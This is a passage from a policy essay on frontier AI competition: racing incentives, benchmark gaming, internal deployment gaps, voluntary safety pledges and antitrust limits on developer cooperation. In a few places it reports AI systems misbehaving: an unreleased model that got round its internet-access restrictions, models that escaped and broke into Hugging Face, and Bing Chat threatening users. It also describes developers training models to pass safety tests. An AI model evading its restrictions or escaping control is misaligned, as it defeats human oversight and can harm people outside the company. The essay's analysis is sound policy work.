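With more than two teams, the middle zone grows and the top one disappears, because a single careless team can win the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) similarly finds that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Both results strengthen the case for a rule that covers all competitors.

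If the final prize is so distant that developers depend mainly on what they earn each round, however, most choose to work safely. Where the risk is small, they can be too careful for their own good, and Han and colleagues conclude that a government should then encourage them to take more risks. Frontier developers earn money from every release and may also be racing for a much larger prize, so it is hard to say which case fits them.

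A regulator would also need to know the chance of a setback. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises later work on the same model, warns that punishing all unsafe behaviour holds back useful innovation when the risk is low. It also warns that data on the risk are scarcest early on, when a government may most want to act.

However, the zones are a poor guide to the public interest, because "social welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff. Even the version with shared disasters spreads the damage only among those in the race. Careless work with a 20% chance of a setback counts as beneficial innovation whether or not the setback would hurt anyone else. The model does identify when developers would gain from a rule that binds them all, but harm to outsiders would justify a rule at lower risks than the table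 suggests.

### Customers and courts

Many models of AI races assume that speed wins and that buyers don't care how a developer achieved it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the field for concentrating on winner-takes-all races. It points out that joint red-teaming or shared work on safety benchmarks could make cooperation more attractive than competition.

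The two-developer game illustrates how much customers would have to care about testing. Suppose that when only one developer skips testing, some buyers wait for the tested model. If the developer that skips loses 10 in sales to them, it still earns 50, more than the 40 it would get by testing. Testing becomes the better choice only if it would lose more than 20. Liability could have the same effect, but it would have to raise the expected cost of accidents to a developer that skips from 20 to more than 40. Buyers can reward testing only if they can tell who has tested, so their influence depends on disclosure from the start, whereas the courts' influence depends on it only once someone needs evidence for a lawsuit.

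*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes a serious case that competition already rewards some kinds of safety. It models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. An agency that invests in safety training lowers its costs and wins business from the others. Each agency considers the business it gains but not what its rivals lose, so together they generally spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits.

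The supplier may invest too little in safety, because its work benefits all the agencies but it recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position. Tsoy's model also covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. Competition may therefore do a good deal to stop chatbots from misquoting a cancellation policy, but much less to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous hacking tool. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raised investment in safety, but a strict one cut profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

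### When test scores become a selling point

If buyers start to choose models by their test results, developers will have a reason to test, but also a reason to focus on raising their scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, investors, 51 customer groups, a regulator, the media and an organisation that publishes scores on 13 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Customers and investors partly follow the scores, so developers invest in whatever seems to raise them. On average, reasoning and coding count for more in the benchmarks than in customers' needs, and late in a simulation run safety counts for too little. A developer can therefore rise in the rankings without serving its customers correspondingly better.

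An obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. In the simulation, when every public benchmark was made secret, the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on 3. The secret questions also weighted skills somewhat differently from the public ones.

One of the three was the benchmark for clinical reasoning, which mainly measured medical knowledge. Developers had improved their models' reasoning instead, because reasoning counted for more across the benchmarks as a whole. The secret version happened to give somewhat more credit for reasoning and less for knowledge, so scores rose, but the models did not become more useful to the people who needed medical knowledge.

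Dave and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, since they chose the benchmarks' weights themselves and a different starting set changed which gaps widened. They also left out the internal safety tests that developers use to make release decisions. Similar trouble would probably arise there if a law led buyers to compare safety scores. A developer could train its model to refuse the kinds of harmful request that appear in the test and neglect other kinds, and a secret test would catch this only if it covered those other kinds.

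Tests also become less informative as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a question is informative only while it is about as hard as the best models can manage. Models outgrow the easy questions first, and few experts can write the hard ones that remain. A company that produces such tests pays the full cost but shares the benefit with buyers, regulators and the public, so it spends too little on keeping the tests valid. Esposito and Zhang propose that test makers publish their procedures and protect the questions currently in use, with independent oversight and steady public funding.

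## How practices move out of sight

In the two-developer game, a fine of 25 stopped working once the government discovered only half of all skipped tests. The game treated that rate as fixed, but real developers can lower it, sometimes without breaking any law.

### Five ways to leave the regulator's view

The most obvious way is concealment, where a developer breaks a rule and then hides or misreports what it did. The regulator, the public and rivals can no longer see the practice, although the employees involved still know about it. A company can also conceal the causes of a public problem. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report, so researchers couldn't learn which technical and organisational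 choices had led to it. They don't accuse Microsoft of breaking a rule.

A developer can keep a model for internal use instead of releasing it, which hides the whole model from the public and rivals. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that users, researchers, journalists and competitors expose problems with released models. If only the company's own staff use a model, the regulator loses these sources and depends on what the company reports.

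Moving work to another country or to an affiliated company hides it from the original regulator, though a regulator elsewhere may be able to see it. New York's RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company might also stay below a law's revenue threshold by placing a project in an affiliate with less revenue, unless the law adds the affiliates' revenues together. Having an affiliate is not in itself a sign of evasion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, names an Irish company as the formal provider of Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area.

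If a developer tests less or keeps fewer records, even the developer knows less about the dangers of its models. A duty to report alarming test results does not apply to a company that never ran the test. This is probably the worst of the five for safety, because a company that conceals a bad result can at least act on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that got round restrictions on its internet access during internal use. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. The company noticed it because few people had access and it was monitoring them. It then paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Without the monitoring, OpenAI might not have known there was a problem to report or fix.

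Finally, information can move into confidential or classified channels, where the regulator still sees it but the public, rivals and independent researchers do not. Governments often arrange this themselves, as the Trump administration did with the classified benchmark in its June 2026 order. The public thereby loses a way to check whether the regulator is doing its job.

### When hiding pays

A simple rule predicts when a company will break a law and hide it. Let C be the cost of complying and K the cost of hiding, such as separate computers and a small team that can keep a secret. Let q be the chance that the regulator finds out, and F the penalty if it does. The company complies if

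C ≤ K + q × F.

If K is 10 and F is 200, hiding costs an average of 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 50 when the chance of detection is 20%, and 110 when it is 50%.

| Rule | Cost of complying | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | 5 | Complies | Complies |
| Ban | 100 | Hides | Complies |

The company would obey the reporting duty even if nobody checked, because hiding costs more than reporting. With a penalty of 200, it would obey the ban only if the regulator detected hiding at least 45% of the time. If the detection rate stayed at 20%, the penalty would have to be at least 450. If the ban cost the company 300, no amount of inspection would be enough with a penalty of 200, since hiding would cost only 210 even if the regulator always found out.

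Stricter rules therefore need stronger detection, and they may also make detection harder. A company that files reports tells the regulator which models it has and whom to ask about them, while a company hiding from a ban reports nothing. A government that expects to need a strict rule later has good reason to start with a light reporting requirement and use the reports to learn where to look. Casper and colleagues recommend a similar order because regulators know too little about the risks. They distinguish rules on what developers may do from rules on how they must do it, and they want governments to start by requiring work that produces evidence.

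The rule leaves out several factors. The company has to guess the chance of detection, and its managers may obey a law they could safely break because they think obeying it is right. Hiding also gets harder as more employees have to keep the secret. But a company that expects its next model to determine which company wins the race may not care about a fine that arrives two years later. California limits fines to $1 million per violation, so for a large developer the fear of losing staff or customers would have to be the main deterrent.

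The rule also doesn't show which law a government should choose. A ban that four out of five companies obey could prevent more harm than a reporting duty that all five obey.

The largest omission is legal avoidance. Suppose a law requires tests costing 30 before release, and a company would lose only 20 in sales by keeping the model to itself. The company would then choose not to release it, and more inspectors wouldn't change that decision because the company has broken no rule and faces no penalty.

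### Models that stay inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, predicted that companies would increasingly reserve their best models for internal use. A model that can do the work of AI researchers replaces a developer's scarcest and most expensive labour, so it could eventually be worth more as a researcher than as a product. If the first company to reach some level of capability stands to take most of the market, it also has reason to stop rivals from using or studying its best model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds that releasing a model that speeds up AI research would also speed up competitors' research.

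The need for revenue, however, gives companies a reason to keep releasing models. In mid-2026, a forum essay called *Model access for third-parties* suggested that the current generation of models might be the last on general sale. When a reader asked how companies would then keep their revenue growing, the essay's author put the chance that this generation would be the last at perhaps 10%. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra to paying customers that September suggests that sales still strongly influence release decisions. Companies without customers are under less financial pressure to release models. Stix and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, so it may never release the models it builds along the way.

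The version of a model that a developer uses internally can differ a good deal from the one customers get. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let the model read the company's code, change it or start training runs. Delaney and colleagues therefore also count using a less restricted version of a released model as internal use. A system card that describes only the public version omits these differences, so some practices stay hidden even after release.

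Models that a company hasn't released can also hurt people outside it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were versions never released to the public, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

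OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues believe the period of internal use before release has become shorter since then, but their example is weak. They cite the three weeks that outside testers had with GPT-5, and acknowledge that OpenAI may have used the model for longer than that.

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Before the internal release, it spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's own systems, the first time it had done such a review. The public learned of the model about a month after the internal release, when a badly configured content system accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal files (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026).

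OpenAI's figures from the same year are minimum delays between a model's internal use and its release. The model that later got round its internet restrictions was still unreleased at the time of the July report, about two months after OpenAI announced a mathematical result it had produced. GPT-6 Astra was in internal use by 7 August, 27 days before its release. *Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months.

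None of these cases shows a company keeping a model internal to avoid a rule. GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI came before any of the current laws on frontier models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few partners because of the model's hacking ability, though Anthropic's own safety framework did not require this. Google's staff were using an internal chatbot during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. Jeff Dean, then a senior Google researcher, has said that the company didn't release it because it made factual mistakes and sometimes said offensive things (Singh, 2026, *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because...*). The worry about evasion is therefore a prediction about what companies will do as release rules become more expensive to follow.

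### What each trigger misses

A rule's trigger largely determines which practices a company can legally keep to itself.

| Trigger | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Release to outsiders | Use before release, and models that never leave the company |
| Training compute | Capable models trained with less compute, and later gains from new tools |
| Company revenue | Well-funded developers that sell little |
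| Extensive internal use | Use that grows gradually with no clear starting point |
| A dangerous test result | Dangers that nobody tested for |
| A fixed reporting date | Changes between one date and the next |

If a law had given the government access to every model 30 days before its public announcement, officials would have received Mythos Preview 12 days after Anthropic's staff did and GPT-4 about five months after OpenAI's staff did. Such a law would also give developers a reason to delay release. In Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, a longer gap between development and release makes it harder for rivals to trust each other to slow down.

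California and New York have partly anticipated this. Kwon and Casper explain that SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deployment as giving a third party access, so the duty to publish a report begins at release. Both laws also require large developers to manage the risks of internal use and to send the state confidential summaries. Developers must review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A model can gradually go from an experiment to something half the company relies on, with no clear point at which extensive use began.

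European law is less settled. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the Act covers internal deployment as an open question. Kwon and Casper lean towards thinking it does, because the Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. They still expect regulators to see mainly the company's general safety framework for a model used only inside the company, since the detailed report on a model is due when it goes on the market.

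A compute threshold avoids the problem of defining release, because training a model takes the same computation whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses it. But the regulator still has to find out about the training. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of advanced models to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Officials can't request material about a model they don't know exists. The bill would also forbid deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as letting the model out of the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the law with an internal model for years unless an employee spoke up. New York's register of developers would help only partly, since it identifies the companies but not their internal models.

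Revenue thresholds are usually meant to spare small firms, but they can also spare a company that keeps its best model to itself, because withholding the model reduces sales. To some extent, then, they work like rules triggered by a model's release. A company such as Safe Superintelligence could train very capable models with investors' money long before it had any revenue.

Rules that apply only after a dangerous test result create the worst incentive, because a developer can avoid them by not testing. A legislator could correct this by requiring the test and using the result only to decide which safeguards apply.

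Assessments on fixed dates are harder to game than assessments tied to releases. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the research organisation METR access to their best internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the companies over a set four-week period, whether or not they were releasing anything, and METR hopes to repeat the exercise. It shows that outsiders can examine unreleased models, at least when the companies agree. Its weakness is that models can change between assessments. A company might assess a model in January and then train it further every day in February, so that the assessment is out of date by March.

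Some people want outside testing to start even earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the barrier that matters, because a sufficiently clever model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). OpenAI has since promised to let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access, according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026). In Congress, the leading proposals in December 2026 included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but the Associated Press found no consensus on what a final law would contain in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

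Governments need a different remedy for developers that move abroad. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register of frontier models in which developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested each model. Businesses would face penalties for buying access to an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without checking their right to work. A foreign developer would then have to register to keep its domestic customers, wherever it trained the model. This could work well against relocation, but it would do little about models that developers use only internally, because no buyer would check their registration.

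A government can combine triggers. A compute threshold could identify which models are covered, the first internal use could start the duty to test, and further tests on fixed dates could catch later changes. Each added trigger also takes up careful developers' time, so combining them is easiest to justify for the few models whose internal use could cause serious harm.

### When secrecy is justified

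Some information is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of a software flaw helps attackers until the owner fixes it. Test questions lose much of their value once developers can train on them. Delaney and colleagues warn that a public description of how a company guards against its own staff could guide a malicious employee. They recommend putting those details in a confidential annex for regulators and publishing a summary of the risks from the model's own misbehaviour.

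A developer can also withhold a model from the public while publishing information about it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a few partners but published a long system card, the first it had issued for a model without general release. Outsiders could read about the model's hacking ability and Anthropic's doubts about its own tests.

Evasive secrecy can use the same vocabulary, and outsiders rarely have good evidence of a company's motives. It is easier to judge the arrangement. Secrecy is more likely to be protective if it meets four conditions:

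- Publication would help someone harm people outside the company, and whoever withholds the information can explain how.
- An independent body with the power to act sees all of it.
- The public knows that something is missing, and roughly what.
- The secrecy ends when the reason for it does, for example when the owner repairs the flaw or the test maker retires the questions.

The confidential annex passes easily, provided the regulator has the power to act on what it reads. Microsoft's silence about Bing Chat does badly, because Casper and colleagues could find no reason for it beyond public relations. Mythos Preview is a mixed case. Anthropic gave a reason for the restrictions after 7 April, and government organisations had tested the model, but the public didn't know it existed during its first month of internal use. Anthropic may have had sound reasons to wait, including commercial ones,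 but saying only that it was using a more capable model would have given attackers little help.

METR saw a lot of private material in its exercise, and stated that its report left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But it let every company withdraw without public notice, so readers would not have known if a company had dropped out because it disliked the findings. METR also admits that it was less demanding about what companies could remove because it needed good relations with them.

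Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* had a similar argument over whether evaluators should reveal what special access they have to models. One thought that revealing it could attract hackers, which is the kind of harm the first condition requires. Another argument for secrecy was that other groups would pester the developers for the same access. A critic replied that developers can simply refuse. The critic is right under the same condition, because extra requests harm nobody outside the company.

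Trade secrets fall between the two kinds. A developer that publishes its training methods loses money without making anyone safer, so it has a fair claim to keep them from rivals, but this doesn't justify keeping them from the regulator. Hadfield compares this to tax, where officials see commercial details that the public never sees.

The regulator's files would then hold every frontier developer's secrets in one place, making them well worth stealing. Anthropic's leak came from an ordinary configuration error at a company with strong reasons to be careful. A regulator should therefore collect only what it can use and protect, and inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's premises instead of keeping copies.

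## Government-backed pledges and cooperation between rivals

Officials can try to persuade AI developers without passing a law. They can call the companies to a meeting, publish guidance, praise or criticise individual firms, and hint that legislation will follow if nothing changes. At a meeting, each company learns what its rivals are willing to promise in public. When officials hint at a law, a company can present extra testing as preparation for rules that everyone will soon have to follow.

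Governments can easily soften the requests they make of AI developers. Trump's June 2026 order asks for only a month of early access to new models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Governments can also award honours. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, on condition that the winners publish certain safety practices. He bases the idea on the Baldrige award for quality, which has no cash prize. One analysis estimated that award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. He also mentions a federal workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Both figures probably overstate the schemes' benefits, because the agency that runs the award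 commissioned the analysis, and safer workplaces are more likely to join a safety programme. A medal would cost almost nothing, so it may be worth trying, but it is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a model a month before a rival.

### Three rounds of promises

The Biden administration obtained its first set of promises in July 2023 from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted that a company would face no punishment for breaking its promises. In May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

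| Pledge | What the companies promised | What they promised to do if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | To test models before release, partly with outside experts; to share information on risks with governments and each other; to protect unreleased weights; to report publicly on models' abilities and limits | Nothing specific |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | To publish a safety framework; to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable; to explain how they will stay below them | Not to develop or deploy the model at all if they cannot keep the risk below the thresholds |
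| White House Accord, 2026 | To monitor models during training and use; to have an internal team check the controls; to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator; to put a board committee in charge of oversight | To fix the problems found |

The Seoul text is the only one of the three that commits companies to stop. The Accord is more specific about who should check whom, but as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single test method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

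Trump called the Accord "morally binding", although nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed earlier pledges in 2023 and 2024.

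The Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, also says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to consult companies and public interest groups and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Legislation became more plausible after the autumn elections. The Associated Press reported in December that Democrats, who want binding safeguards, would take control of Congress in the new year.

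### How well companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on the 2023 pledges. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights without saying so. Outsiders can't tell from a zero whether the company kept its promise.

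The Seoul commitments at least produced frameworks that outsiders could read and grade. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, although the Seoul text had asked for such thresholds. Many of the frameworks use words like "severe" but include no way to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

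Some frameworks became weaker when companies revised them. A revision can be a sensible response to new evidence, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether it is unless the company lists its changes and gives reasons. California's SB 53 may make this worse. Developers can now be fined for violating their own frameworks, so their lawyers have reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones.

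Putting a number in a pledge doesn't help much if only the company can check whether it was met. OpenAI publicly promised one of its safety teams 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time. According to Arbel, the team got 1% to 2%.

Making a pledge requires little of a company at first, and the public can check only the parts that produce results visible outside the company. Governments could improve these pledges with little effort by asking signatories to promise visible results by a set date, such as publishing a list of completed tests by the end of March.

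### Promises to stop

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, long contained a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

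In the two-developer game, a company whose rival skips testing earns 10 if it tests and 30 if it skips too. It will therefore keep its promise to test only if the trust it would lose by breaking that promise is worth more than 20. A pledge also binds only the companies willing to make it, and while they keep it, they leave more of the market to companies that made no pledge.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

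Conditional promises like these are more believable than unconditional ones, because the company has less reason to break them. OpenAI's clause might even discourage carelessness, since a careless rival can expect OpenAI to speed up in response. But a single careless developer anywhere in the world is enough to trigger the clause. Its best feature is the duty to announce an adjustment, which would make any loosening public so that others could challenge it.

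Anthropic's new condition is harder to check because outsiders don't know how large the company thinks its lead is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Auditors can't test that commitment against a threshold, because it depends on what the company believes.

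Companies can still pause briefly without any agreement. OpenAI halted some training runs for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, although no rival had promised to wait. But OpenAI had its own urgent need to control its models. Pausing for six months for the safety of outsiders would be a much greater sacrifice.

### The promise to let evaluators in

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. In it, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

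OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not back any specific policy. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, both companies and four others signed the Accord, including its clause on outside auditors. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

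This looks something like a norm cascade, with one company moving first and others following within weeks. But all of the companies had just seen the Hugging Face attack and faced the same alarmed public, so they may have been reacting to that rather than to each other. The practice also weakened somewhat as it spread. An auditor under the Accord assesses a company's controls, which could mean a short visit once a year, while Amodei's evaluators would be there all the time.

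If the promises are kept, evaluators inside a company could see models that it never releases, which would address the largest gap in the existing rules. The promises would also make it harder for a company to build the kind of secret lead that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The norm of AI developers pausing unilaterally weakened in the same year that the norm of letting outsiders examine their work grew stronger. Competition probably explains much of this. Anthropic would lose customers to OpenAI if it paused for long, but not if it let an outside evaluator work in its offices. Governments can therefore expect more success in persuading developers to be open than in persuading them to delay.

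Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow, but suggested that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. This would ease the rush to release, but it would also widen the gap between the models a company uses and the ones that outsiders can examine.

### When safety culture comes before the law

Amodei calls his theory of how good practices spread the "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the research that Stelling and colleagues cite also suggests that AI companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects hiring or relations with regulators. This pressure works best on practices that applicants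 can see and care about.

He admits a difficulty in the theory, which is that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

Arbel gives two examples of industries that improved safety before the law required it. In 1959, Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard and let its competitors use the design, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. Many in the industry believed that safety didn't sell, and Ford had gained no competitive advantage from offering belts as a $9 extra in 1956. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which taught professional safety norms before regulators wrote them down.

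These examples show that companies can move first, but that a norm may need a lot of help afterwards. Three-point belts became universal only decades after Volvo's decision. Belts also protect car buyers, who can reward the maker, whereas many AI tests protect people other than the developer's customers. The nuclear operators were mostly local monopolies with little to fear from a rival opening a plant sooner, and they already answered to a federal agency that licensed their reactors. AI developers have neither advantage, and their best substitute for a licensing agency may be a credible threat of legislation.

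### What rivals can share

Developers can reduce some risks by exchanging information, and in 2023 they founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to do so. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats to them, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm.

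Developers have gone further since the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver to hold such talks, according to The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Developers can lower the cost of safety work by sharing it, but that alone doesn't end a race. If joint work made the tests free in the two-developer game, each developer would earn 50 instead of 40 when both tested, but either could still earn 60 by skipping the tests, because skipping gives it a head start. To remove the head start, the developers would have to agree on when to release or how fast to advance, and competition law is strictest about agreements of that kind.

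### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and plain agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. For others they apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

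A joint slowdown could count as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would supply new capabilities more slowly than if they competed. If it did, a good safety reason would probably not be a valid defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978 from a society of engineers that barred its members from discussing prices with customers until after being hired. The society claimed that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

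The form of an agreement therefore matters a good deal. Holland & Knight distinguish a joint promise to slow development from a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have talked themselves into a difficult position. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that they could have stressed joint safety procedures and let delayed releases follow.

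In the same article, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, suggests that a slowdown could survive in court. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and he thinks they would be protected by a legal doctrine that permits restraints serving a wider legitimate collaboration. His argument is plausible if a disaster would otherwise shut down much of the industry, but a company would have to persuade a judge of that risk before the disaster had happened.

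An agreement to limit safety can also be illegal. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, after working together on emissions technology, they agreed not to do better than the law demanded. An agreement between AI developers not to exceed a certain level of testing could meet the same objection. A joint standard should therefore be a minimum, which leaves each developer free to do more.

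### Exemption, safe harbour or guidance

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

| Route | Who provides it | What it gives companies | Main weakness |
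|---|---|---|---|
| General guidance | The competition agencies | A description of cooperation that they don't expect to challenge | Doesn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | The Justice Department or the FTC, on request | An answer about one specific plan | Covers only that plan, and doesn't bind private plaintiffs |
| Safe harbour | Congress, or an agency for its own cases | Protection for companies that meet set conditions | Courts may have to decide whether a company met them |
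| Exemption | Congress | Freedom from competition law for a type of conduct | Could shelter a cartel, and is hard to withdraw |

Agencies can't create exemptions from antitrust law. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a statement in January 2025 on workers who organise, it interpreted an exemption that Congress had already passed, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can reduce the damages those projects might have to pay. Holland & Knight think it would protect a pacing agreement only in part.

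The closest precedent for guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the FTC and the Justice Department. The agencies said that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical details of attacks and defences, as long as they did not also share prices, output or business plans. That description fits a jailbreak warning well, but not an agreement on release dates.

American officials have shown more interest in guidance than in an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because together the two could shut out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. His department was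 also considering new guidance. Two senior Biden administration officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also opposed special treatment for AI.

The EU's antitrust chief argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar point, saying that nobody would buy a dangerous product. Both claims are reasonable for errors that hurt customers, but they don't cover harm to bystanders, such as people whose systems an escaped model attacks.

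An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC had also opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios described it as an inquiry into AI safety, which is separate from the question of whether the companies may cooperate.

### A cartel or a safety measure?

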